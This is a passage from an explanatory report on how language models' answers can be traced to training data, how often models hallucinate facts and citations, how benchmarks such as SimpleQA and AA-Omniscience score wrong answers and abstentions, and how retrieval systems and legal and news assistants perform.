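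The same pattern helps to explain wrong answers. TrackStar found a passage supporting the wrong answer for only 28.5% of the 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. Many of those supported answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, where the answer key had "comedian". The passages it found for the other errors mostly matched a name or part of one. When a model makes a mistake, there may therefore be no false web page behind it for a developer to find.

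Chang and colleagues found that influence and support came closer together as models grew and trained for longer, so the two may overlap more in today's larger models. But success on small tests is a poor guide to success on large ones. When they gave the TRAK method 300 distracting sentences per fact, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means a supporting sentence always ranks first. With 19.6 million sentences to choose from, it scored 0.001.

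### Matching answers to the training text

OLMoTrace avoids gradients altogether and looks for exact matches. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models' training data. For one of these models, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens:

1. It finds every passage in the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
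2. It keeps the passages that are least likely to occur by chance, which favours long ones with unusual words. An answer of 458 tokens leaves 23 of them.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and duplicate documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25 by their relevance to the question and answer.

The search is fast because the developers sort every position in the training text in advance, alphabetically by the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, because the longest match must be next to where the phrase would go. In a test with 98 conversations, answers averaged 458 tokens and a search took about 4.5 seconds.

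A match can be a useful lead. When an OLMo model stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the document and usually find the address of the original web page. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from other documents with different wording. The matching document may also be wrong or fictional. In another of their examples, OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits.

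Matches are also often only fragments of a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example in which the matches for an answer about Celine Dion include "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and, separately, "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne". If these are the longest matches, no training document contains the whole sentence in that wording. This sentence is true, but a model could also join fragments of two accurate pages into a false sentence, and every part of it would still have a match.

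Rewording hides a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens its ranking score was 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method's. Each new name broke a match, and the short pieces left over appeared in many unrelated files.

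OLMoTrace would work for any model if its operator had the full training data. Commercial developers usually keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot run the search. Influence functions require the model's weights as well as the data. An outsider can search the web for a supporting page, as a feature of Google's Gemini app does, but this doesn't show that the page was in the training data. That matters little to an organisation that only wants to know whether a statement is true, since a reliable page is useful whether or not the model was trained on it. It matters more to someone investigating why a model keeps making the same mistake.

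### Training a model to name its sources

Developers could also put the sources into the training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) created 100,000 short documents from facts about invented people. They gave each document an identifier made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, then used questions about half of them to teach it to answer with an identifier. They tested it with questions about the other half.

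The identifier's position made a large difference. When it appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model learned the facts but was poor at linking them to the identifier. With the identifier at the end, the model had learned to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Allen-Zhu and Li saw the same failure when they trained on one biography per person.

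Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked better. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. The repetition added about 80% more tokens to the training data and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A version with fewer added tokens kept one identifier at the end of each document and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. The model also needed to see each document several times with its sentences in different orders.

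Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used real documents instead of invented biographies and identified them by their titles. Their baseline, passive indexing, adds the title to the end of each chunk of text. Active indexing also trains the model on generated questions and answers that go from a title to its facts and from facts to the titles of documents that support them. The table gives the percentage of citations that counted as correct for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and for GPT-4.1, which had only three examples to follow.

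| Documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers, but none of its citations matched the right paper. A model can evidently store a fact without any usable link to where it appeared. The comparison with the Qwen models is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because they could only choose from a list of existing titles. A language model had also made up names for web pages without good titles, and GPT-4.1 could not have known those names.

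Extra passes through the invented documents raised the passively trained model's accuracy at naming a title from the full document from 27.0% to 74.6%. But when the model had only a question and its own answer, accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, accuracy on the same task was 54.2%. On average, 207 of the 6,822 titles were closer in meaning to the answer than the right title was, so the model was not just picking the most similar one.

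Active indexing used seven times as many generated tokens as the original documents contained, which would take a lot of compute for trillions of tokens. About two-thirds of the citations in the main test were still wrong, although the scoring probably rejected some that did support the answer. The model can cite only known titles, so every cited document exists, but it may not contain the fact. Because the model predicts a title as it predicts any other text, even a correct citation does not prove that the document caused the answer.

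### Using the training text to decide when to abstain

Public training data can also show whether a model ever had a chance to learn an answer. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, used Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters trained on 207 billion tokens of public text. For thousands of trivia questions, they searched this text for documents containing the question's key names and the answer. A second language model judged whether any document was enough to answer the question. If none was, they searched by meaning before calling the question unanswerable. The second model's judgements agreed with people's in 82.8% of cases, and people agreed with one another in 89.5%.

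An earlier method classed a question as unanswerable if the model failed to answer it correctly every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that the training data contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions classed this way. The result resembles the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found in much larger models, but it is weaker evidence that the facts were in the weights, because a fact can appear in the training data without being stored in a usable form. Pythia's token probabilities were almost the same for answerable and unanswerable questions, so they did not help identify the gaps.

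Their system, RETAIN, therefore searches the training text for each question and retrieves ten passages. A version of Pythia trained to check passages then determines whether any of them is sufficient to answer the question. If none is, the system responds "I don't know". Otherwise, another trained version answers with the passage included in its input.

Given only an instruction to say when it didn't know, Pythia answered about 11,050 of 11,266 test questions, about 3,340 of them correctly. RETAIN answered about 9,320, about 5,850 of them correctly. These counts follow from the precision and recall that Kusuma and colleagues report. Wrong answers fell by more than half, from about 7,700 to 3,470. Better abstention cannot explain most of this improvement, because only 594 questions were unanswerable and the number of right answers also rose. RETAIN works largely because the model rereads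 the relevant passage.

### References written from memory

When asked for its sources, a chatbot without a search tool writes each reference one token at a time, like the rest of its answer. The format is easy to learn because references look alike. Details such as page numbers and DOIs (codes that identify publications) are harder to learn because they are nearly as arbitrary as birthdays. A model can therefore produce a reference that looks complete without having stored the work it describes, or name a real paper that had nothing to do with its answer.

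Controlled tests have found that language models often fabricate references. Walters and Wilder reported in 2023 that 18–55% of the references in literature reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were fabricated. Chelli and colleagues found rates of up to 91.4% in a 2024 test on medical reviews. A 2026 comparison of 13 models found rates from 14% to 95%. These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different models, prompts and definitions of fabrication, and the older figures are for models that few people still use. Models also often misattribute works that do exist, at rates of 24–46% in studies cited by Huang and colleagues.

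Searching for the title will usually expose an invented work. A real work with wrong details needs a different check, because the search will find the work and may seem to confirm the reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) mainly studied the second problem. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for entries in BibTeX, a format that lists a reference's details in separate fields. The models could search the web, so the results do not measure memory alone.

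The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Of the 1,372 faulty entries, 895 had one or two wrong or missing fields. In 14, at least three fields came from a different source, which the researchers call wholesale substitution. The other 463 had several errors of mixed kinds. Checking only whether a cited paper exists would miss most of these errors. Wrong authors, years and journals tended to occur together, so checking those three fields is a quick way to detect that a model has described the wrong paper. An audit of NeurIPS 2025 papers likewise found that every fabricated reference had errors of more than one kind.

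Accuracy fell from 92.7% of fields for highly cited papers to 65.0% for recent ones. For page numbers, it fell from 93.2% to 41.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret this as a sign that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. That is plausible, since GPT-5 got 85.1% of fields right on 49 entries it wrote without searching, 48 of them for highly cited papers. But highly cited papers are also easier to find online, and the researchers acknowledge they could not tell whether a model had copied a detail from a page or generated it from memory.

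The most effective remedy tested was to fetch the publisher's record from a database and have the model use it to correct its entry. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It corrected 57.9% of the entries with only one or two errors, but just 2 of the 14 in which the model had substituted another source.

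## Tests of what models answer without documents

An organisation that can't trace a model's answers can still measure how often they are right. A closed-book test puts questions with known answers to a model that has no search tool or documents. The score depends heavily on which questions the test contains and on how it treats "I don't know".

SimpleQA is the OpenAI test on which o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. One of its questions is in which years the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A second language model compares each response with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Developers often report only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, although Kalai and colleagues point out that SimpleQA was not meant to be reported this way.

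### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy scores an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so an unsure model can only gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer.

They also examined ten evaluations from prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave virtually no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

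Some tests report calibration error as well as accuracy, as Humanity's Last Exam does for its 2,500 expert-level questions. Reporting both doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that got every question wrong and gave each answer 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and model versions. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect specialised hallucination tests to have little effect as long as the main tests reward guessing. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect because they did not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

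A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L.

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means p × (1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, with a penalty of 3 more than 75%, and with a penalty of 9 more than 90%. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented capacity limit for a lift could injure someone while a made-up expansion of PGGB does little harm.

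### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't apply this rule unless it is given the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. The model can then decide when to guess, like a student who knows how an exam is marked.

They tested the idea in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was the simplest kind of agreement check, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent.

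The table shows each result without the check and then with it. The middle columns are for questions that did not mention scoring. The last column gives the average score per question when the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
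| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also removed some of every model's right answers. A developer who judged models by accuracy would have rejected it. With the scoring rule stated, the check raised all four models' scores, and it also did so at penalties of 3 and 9.

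It also raised scores by 1 or 2 points out of 100 when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. The researchers used a different procedure there. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The gain shows that a second look can improve a guess, not that abstaining can raise accuracy.

Penalising errors without telling the model would also have favoured the check, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 under that scoring. Stating the rule lets the model adjust to it, and this alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. The adjustment was far from complete. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, lower than a program that always answered "I don't know".

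In a separate run with two smaller models, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly when the prompt did not mention scoring, and abstained on the rest. When told that only correct answers counted, which encourages guessing, it almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its errors rose to 76.7%. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions and got about 6 more right. Roughly one in ten of the extra answers was correct, so most of its earlier abstentions were evidently justified.

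Kalai and colleagues call the experiment "stylized". They used default settings, did not adjust for cost, and warn against reading the results as a controlled comparison of the four models. They chose the agreement check because it is simple, and other methods may work better. They acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. The experiment also counts every response as right, wrong or abstained, so it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1837". Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in how others score its models, though this doesn't affect whether their argument about incentives is sound.

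### How AA-Omniscience measures wrong answers

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test that counts wrong answers against a model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*).

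The system revised or discarded ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the final version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system also removed questions about the sources themselves, such as when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. It tried every question on models from several developers and used the results to keep the test difficult.

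Before each question, the model gets an instruction to answer only if it is confident and a statement that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then puts the response into one of four groups. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model would need to check a table counts as not attempted.

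If T is the number of questions, c the number of correct answers and w the number of wrong ones, the three measures are

accuracy = c/T,

hallucination rate = w/(T − c),

net score = 100 × (c − w)/T.

The net score is the average score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, multiplied by 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains gets 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

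The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, but the name can suggest a share of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These figures can't be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, which is about 40% of all questions.

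### Current scores

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in December 2026. At its maximum reasoning setting, the model answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was about 57% (12 of 21). Because Artificial Analysis rounds its published figures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

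Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its high reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting have the lowest hallucination rates, both about 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Argon's accuracy as 48%. At its high setting, Carbon was more accurate, at 58%, but its hallucination rate was 11%. The same article reports a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which together imply an accuracy of about 65%.

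The next table converts these figures into approximate numbers per 1,000 questions. The last column gives the share of answers that were wrong, excluding partial answers and abstentions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | About 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% | 21% |
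| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 580 | 45 | 375 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% | 4% |

About one in eight of Fable's answers to these questions were wrong. Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable but gave more wrong answers, because it had learned fewer of the facts.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 9. If it then learns the answers to 5 of those 9, its hallucination rate rises from 57% (12/21) to 75% (12/16), though it still gets only 12 questions wrong.

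A high rate does not prove poor calibration either. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 910 answers with 87% confidence in each would get about 118 wrong on average, nearly as many as Fable did. Giving all 910 answers would still be the right choice under the net score, which rewards answering whenever confidence is above 50%.

A model can get a low rate by declining most questions, so a low rate is not proof of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%, although its 1.7 billion parameters can store far fewer facts than those of the leading models. On an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1%.

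### Which kind of model suits which use

Fable gives far more right answers than Argon, but also far more wrong ones, so the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, Fable averages about 0.79 − 0.12L points per question and Argon about 0.48 − 0.02L. The two scores are equal when L is about 3, so Argon is the better choice on questions like these if one wrong answer does more harm than three right ones do good. This calculation assumes that each model's rates of right and wrong answers would stay the same, although the open-rubric experiment suggests that stating the penalty would change them somewhat.

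A lawyer who half remembers a case and plans to look it up anyway may prefer Fable, because a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes. Argon is more useful for an automated system that sends out answers nobody checks, especially if the system can pass the other half of the questions to a search tool or a person. Jackson and colleagues made a similar point in 2025 about Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, low at the time. They suggested that such models suit systems with tools, because the model abstains when it lacks a fact and the system can then look the fact up.

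The net score can hide this choice. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the test's original questions, reported nearly equal net scores for Argon (42) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (43). Per 100 questions, Argon gave 50 right answers and 7 or 8 wrong ones, while Astra gave 63 right answers and about 19 wrong ones.

The leading model also varied by subject at the test's launch. Claude 4.1 Opus scored best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. General ability predicted net scores poorly. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer model that did better on most other tests. The results for an organisation's own field are therefore more useful to it than the overall ranking.

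### How the scores have changed since 2025

When Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. The announcement reported that all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. A program that abstained on every question would have come fourth among the 36 models in the paper. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

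Fable's 67 is not directly comparable with those scores because the questions have changed. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy or were in the published sample, revised existing ones that were ambiguous or had faulty answers, and added new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Most models score lower on it, so a direct comparison probably understates the improvement since 2025.

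Anthropic's and Google's models seem to have improved in different ways. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the original questions correctly and about 31% wrongly, a hallucination rate of 48%. Fable's rate is slightly higher, so it makes far fewer errors because it answers more questions correctly, not because it abstains more readily. Google's Argon has a lower accuracy than Gemini 3 Pro had a year earlier (48% against 54%), but its hallucination rate is 4% instead of 88%. A developer can evidently reduce wrong answers a great deal without adding knowledge, but the model then abstains much more often.

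Argon's result is stronger than the theory of abstention might have suggested. In a simulation cited by Yona and colleagues, a model had to withhold about half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. Argon abstains or answers only partially on about half of the questions, but nobody outside Google can tell how many of those it would have got right.

A model's hallucination rate may also be quite different with another set of questions or instructions. Argon's rate was 15% on the original questions in September and 4% on version 1.1 in October, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Neither of the articles that report these results explains Argon's drop.

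Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Argon gave about 20 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for up to half of those.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A wrong answer on SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience can mean either that the model hasn't stored the fact or that it has stored it but can't recall it. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to tell these cases apart, and it is the test behind their distinction between encoding a fact and knowing it. A language model chose facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, wrote questions about them, and used Google Search to discard questions with more than one possible answer. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each. The researchers put the questions to 13 models, with and without intermediate reasoning, and collected more than 4 million responses.

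Two of the ten questions test encoding. In each, the model sees the original text, about 116 words on average, up to the point where the key name appears. The fact counts as encoded if the model answers either question correctly. The model is not allowed to reason before answering, because it could then work out the answer from other facts.

Four more questions test recall without the passage, and a fact counts as recalled only if the model passes all four. This stricter standard partly explains why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning. A model that passed each recall question 93% of the time, independently of the others, would fail at least one of the four for about a quarter of the facts (1 − 0.93⁴).

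But the strict standard applied to all facts equally, so it can't be the reason recall was so much worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Kandpal and colleagues had found that models answer questions about rare facts badly. For the largest current models, recalling such facts now seems to be a bigger problem than storing them, at least where Wikipedia covers them.

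The reversal curse also seems to be a problem with recalling facts that the model has stored. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. In the four multiple-choice questions, where the models only had to recognise the right answer, reversed questions were no harder than the others. The models therefore seem to store the connection in a form they can use in both directions, though they often fail to produce the answer when they aren't shown options. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference.

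When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not give directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts, rather than guess or deduce new ones. Reasoning helped most with the facts that models were least able to recall directly. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of obscure facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. Even with reasoning, the leading models could not recall 11–12% of the facts.

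Larger models stored more facts, as expected from the experiments on bits per parameter. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that it had encoded but could not recall rose with model size, reaching 40% without reasoning and 33% with it. Within this family, larger models were not clearly better at recalling the facts they had stored.

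The encoding figures are high partly because WikiProfile uses only unchanging facts from Wikipedia, a source that developers are likely to favour. Such facts are fairly prominent, so many other pages repeat them. The passage also gives the model strong cues that a real question would lack. The researchers accept that their findings may not hold for other kinds of text. A figure of 95–98% for Wikipedia gives an organisation little evidence about a model's knowledge of, say, building regulations or industrial pump specifications.

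GPT-5's results show that a model's score can depend heavily on the choice of questions. After reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall only about an eighth of WikiProfile's facts, but it correctly answered just 49% of SimpleQA's questions and 39% of AA-Omniscience's. The three tests also differed in settings and grading, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

### From test scores to an organisation's own error rate

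An organisation cannot use any of these percentages as the error rate for its own questions. The questions in AA-Omniscience were chosen to be hard for models and answerable only by experts, so most users will see fewer errors than its scores imply. For example, staff might ask 900 routine questions and 100 as hard as the test's. If the model gets 1% of the routine questions and 12% of the hard ones wrong, it will make 9 + 12 = 21 errors in 1,000 answers, or about 2%.

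Tests can also overstate how reliable a model will be in use. A company's own prices, contracts and procedures may never have appeared in public text, so a model that answers questions about them from its parameters can only guess. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models by reliability may not hold in other situations or for questions of a different difficulty.

An organisation can run its own closed-book test, but it needs many questions to show that a model's error rate is low. If a model answers 300 representative questions without an error, its true error rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would do so only about 5% of the time. Thirty questions without an error would show only that the rate is probably below about 10%. Argon's and Fable's scores suggest that the organisation would also have to repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

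Accuracy on short questions is weak evidence of accuracy in long answers. A report or a biography contains many facts, and one error may be enough to spoil it. If each of ten facts had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were right would be about 60%. In practice the facts are not independent, and a model writing freely does not have to include any particular fact. It might omit facts it has low confidence in, or it might guess a date or a name because that kind of text usually includes one. Tests that ask for one fact at a time do not measure how often either happens.

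All the models in these tests also answered without a search tool. A model with one may look up an answer it would otherwise guess, so its error rate could be much lower. Stored facts still matter even with search, because the model has to work out what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that takes MCP to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

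## Tests of systems that give the model documents

Someone who doesn't know what MCP means can paste the standard's documentation into the question or let a search tool fetch it. The model then has the documentation in its input, and a reader can open the same text. Many organisations rely on this method, called retrieval or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to make up for gaps and errors in the model's stored facts.

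### How retrieval works

A typical system answers a question in four steps:

1. It turns the question into a search query. A simple system uses the question as it stands. In newer systems the model writes the query, and can search again after reading the results.
2. A search program ranks passages against the query. BM25 compares words. A dense retriever converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by the dot product of the two lists.
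3. The system puts the best few passages into the context window, each with a label.
4. The model generates an answer from the question and the passages together, and adds labels or links as citations.

The retrieved passages make some continuations more probable, but the model can still generate a statement that isn't in any of them. The model also generates its citations, but unlike a reference written from memory, these can point to a document the system fetched, so a reader can check the statement against it.

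Suppose a voter asks for the deadline to register. The answer can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Search finds nothing relevant | The results cover another state, and the model gives a date from memory |
| The document is wrong or outdated | A page from 2024 gives that year's deadline |
| The model misreads the passage | It gives the deadline for postal forms as the one for registering in person |
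| The citation doesn't support the sentence | The date is right, but the linked page only explains who may vote |
| A stored fact overrides the document | The page gives the new deadline, and the answer gives the old one |

The first failure alone can lower a model's score substantially. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues measured it in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), using a small standard model that answered from retrieved Wikipedia passages. The model scored 86.1 out of 100 when the right passage was among the results and 54.3 when it was not.

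### When a document contradicts a stored fact

When a document contradicts what a model has stored in its weights, the model can err by trusting either one. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six leading models questions together with passages in which they had altered the answer. The models often replaced their own correct answer with the false one from the passage. They did so less often when the altered answer was wildly implausible, and more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own first answer.

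Models can also make the opposite error. Rao and Callison-Burch concluded that models writing bibliography entries relied heavily on memory even when they could search. Doc-to-LoRA similarly had trouble with facts that contradicted the original training.

Always trusting the document would not be the right policy. Let d be the share of documents of a certain kind that are right, and s the share of stored facts of a certain kind that are right. If a document and a stored fact disagree, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the document is the right one is

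d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + s(1 − d)].

Suppose a model's memory is right 80% of the time (s = 0.8). When the memory and a document disagree and only one is right, an official price list that is right 95% of the time will be the correct source in 83% of cases, while an old forum post that is right 60% of the time will be correct in only 27%. To choose well, the model therefore needs reasonable estimates of both its own accuracy and the document's, and models often estimate their own accuracy poorly.

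### Models trained to know very little

Cohen and colleagues tried to avoid conflicts between recalled facts and supplied documents by training models that have almost no facts to recall. Before pretraining, a program replaced the names of people, places, organisations, products and so on with placeholders such as PERSON184, but left dates and quantities in the text. A placeholder stays the same throughout one document but has no fixed meaning across documents. "Barack Obama was born in" becomes something like "PERSON184 was born in", so the model can learn how biographies are structured but not where Obama was born.

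When someone asks a question, the system masks the names in the question and in any documents, the model answers with placeholders, and the system puts the names back. The researchers trained pairs of models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. The two models in a pair differed only in whether their training text had names, and the researchers fine-tuned both on each task. These are the results for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens:

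| Test | Standard model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims), with retrieved passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The relative gain was 26% on Natural Questions and 20% on TriviaQA, but only 6% on FEVER. The knowledgeless model also abstained on 17–20% of questions, compared with 10–13%. When the model could decide whether to search, it searched on 56% of Natural Questions items instead of 41%, and its rate of unsupported answers was 13.2% instead of 21.5%.

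Two checks suggest that the gain came from masking the names. Damaging the training text in other ways, such as masking random tokens or shuffling the names, helped only slightly. When the researchers masked 50%, 75% and then all of the names their program had found, recall from memory fell at each step while scores with documents rose.

Without a document, the model is nearly useless for facts, as the first row of the table shows. The masking program also missed an estimated 10–13% of names, and it usually gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, which hides the fact that they are the same person. Developers can't easily convert an existing model either. Continuing a standard model's training on masked text lowered its average recall only from 34.1% to 28.5%, while a model trained on masked text from the start had an average recall of 2.9%.

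The largest training set had 20 billion tokens, while developers of commercial models use trillions. Cohen and colleagues accept that the effect may differ at that scale. A large model might learn to use documents well without losing its stored facts, and the method would then be much less useful.

### Legal research tools

In 2024, researchers at Stanford University ran an early test of whether a trusted collection of documents is enough to prevent hallucinations. They put just over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search databases of cases and other legal material before answering. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited an authority that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17–33% of their responses, compared with 43% for GPT-4 answering without documents.

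One test question wrongly assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added further false details. Better documents alone would not have fixed that answer, because the tool also had to reject the question's false premise. The vendors have since changed their products, so the percentages describe only the earlier versions.

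### Answers about the news

The largest test of answers about news is the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions. They rated 2,709 responses on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they added editorial comment.

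"News Integrity in AI Assistants" found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' responses to questions about the news. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of responses, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 15–24% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

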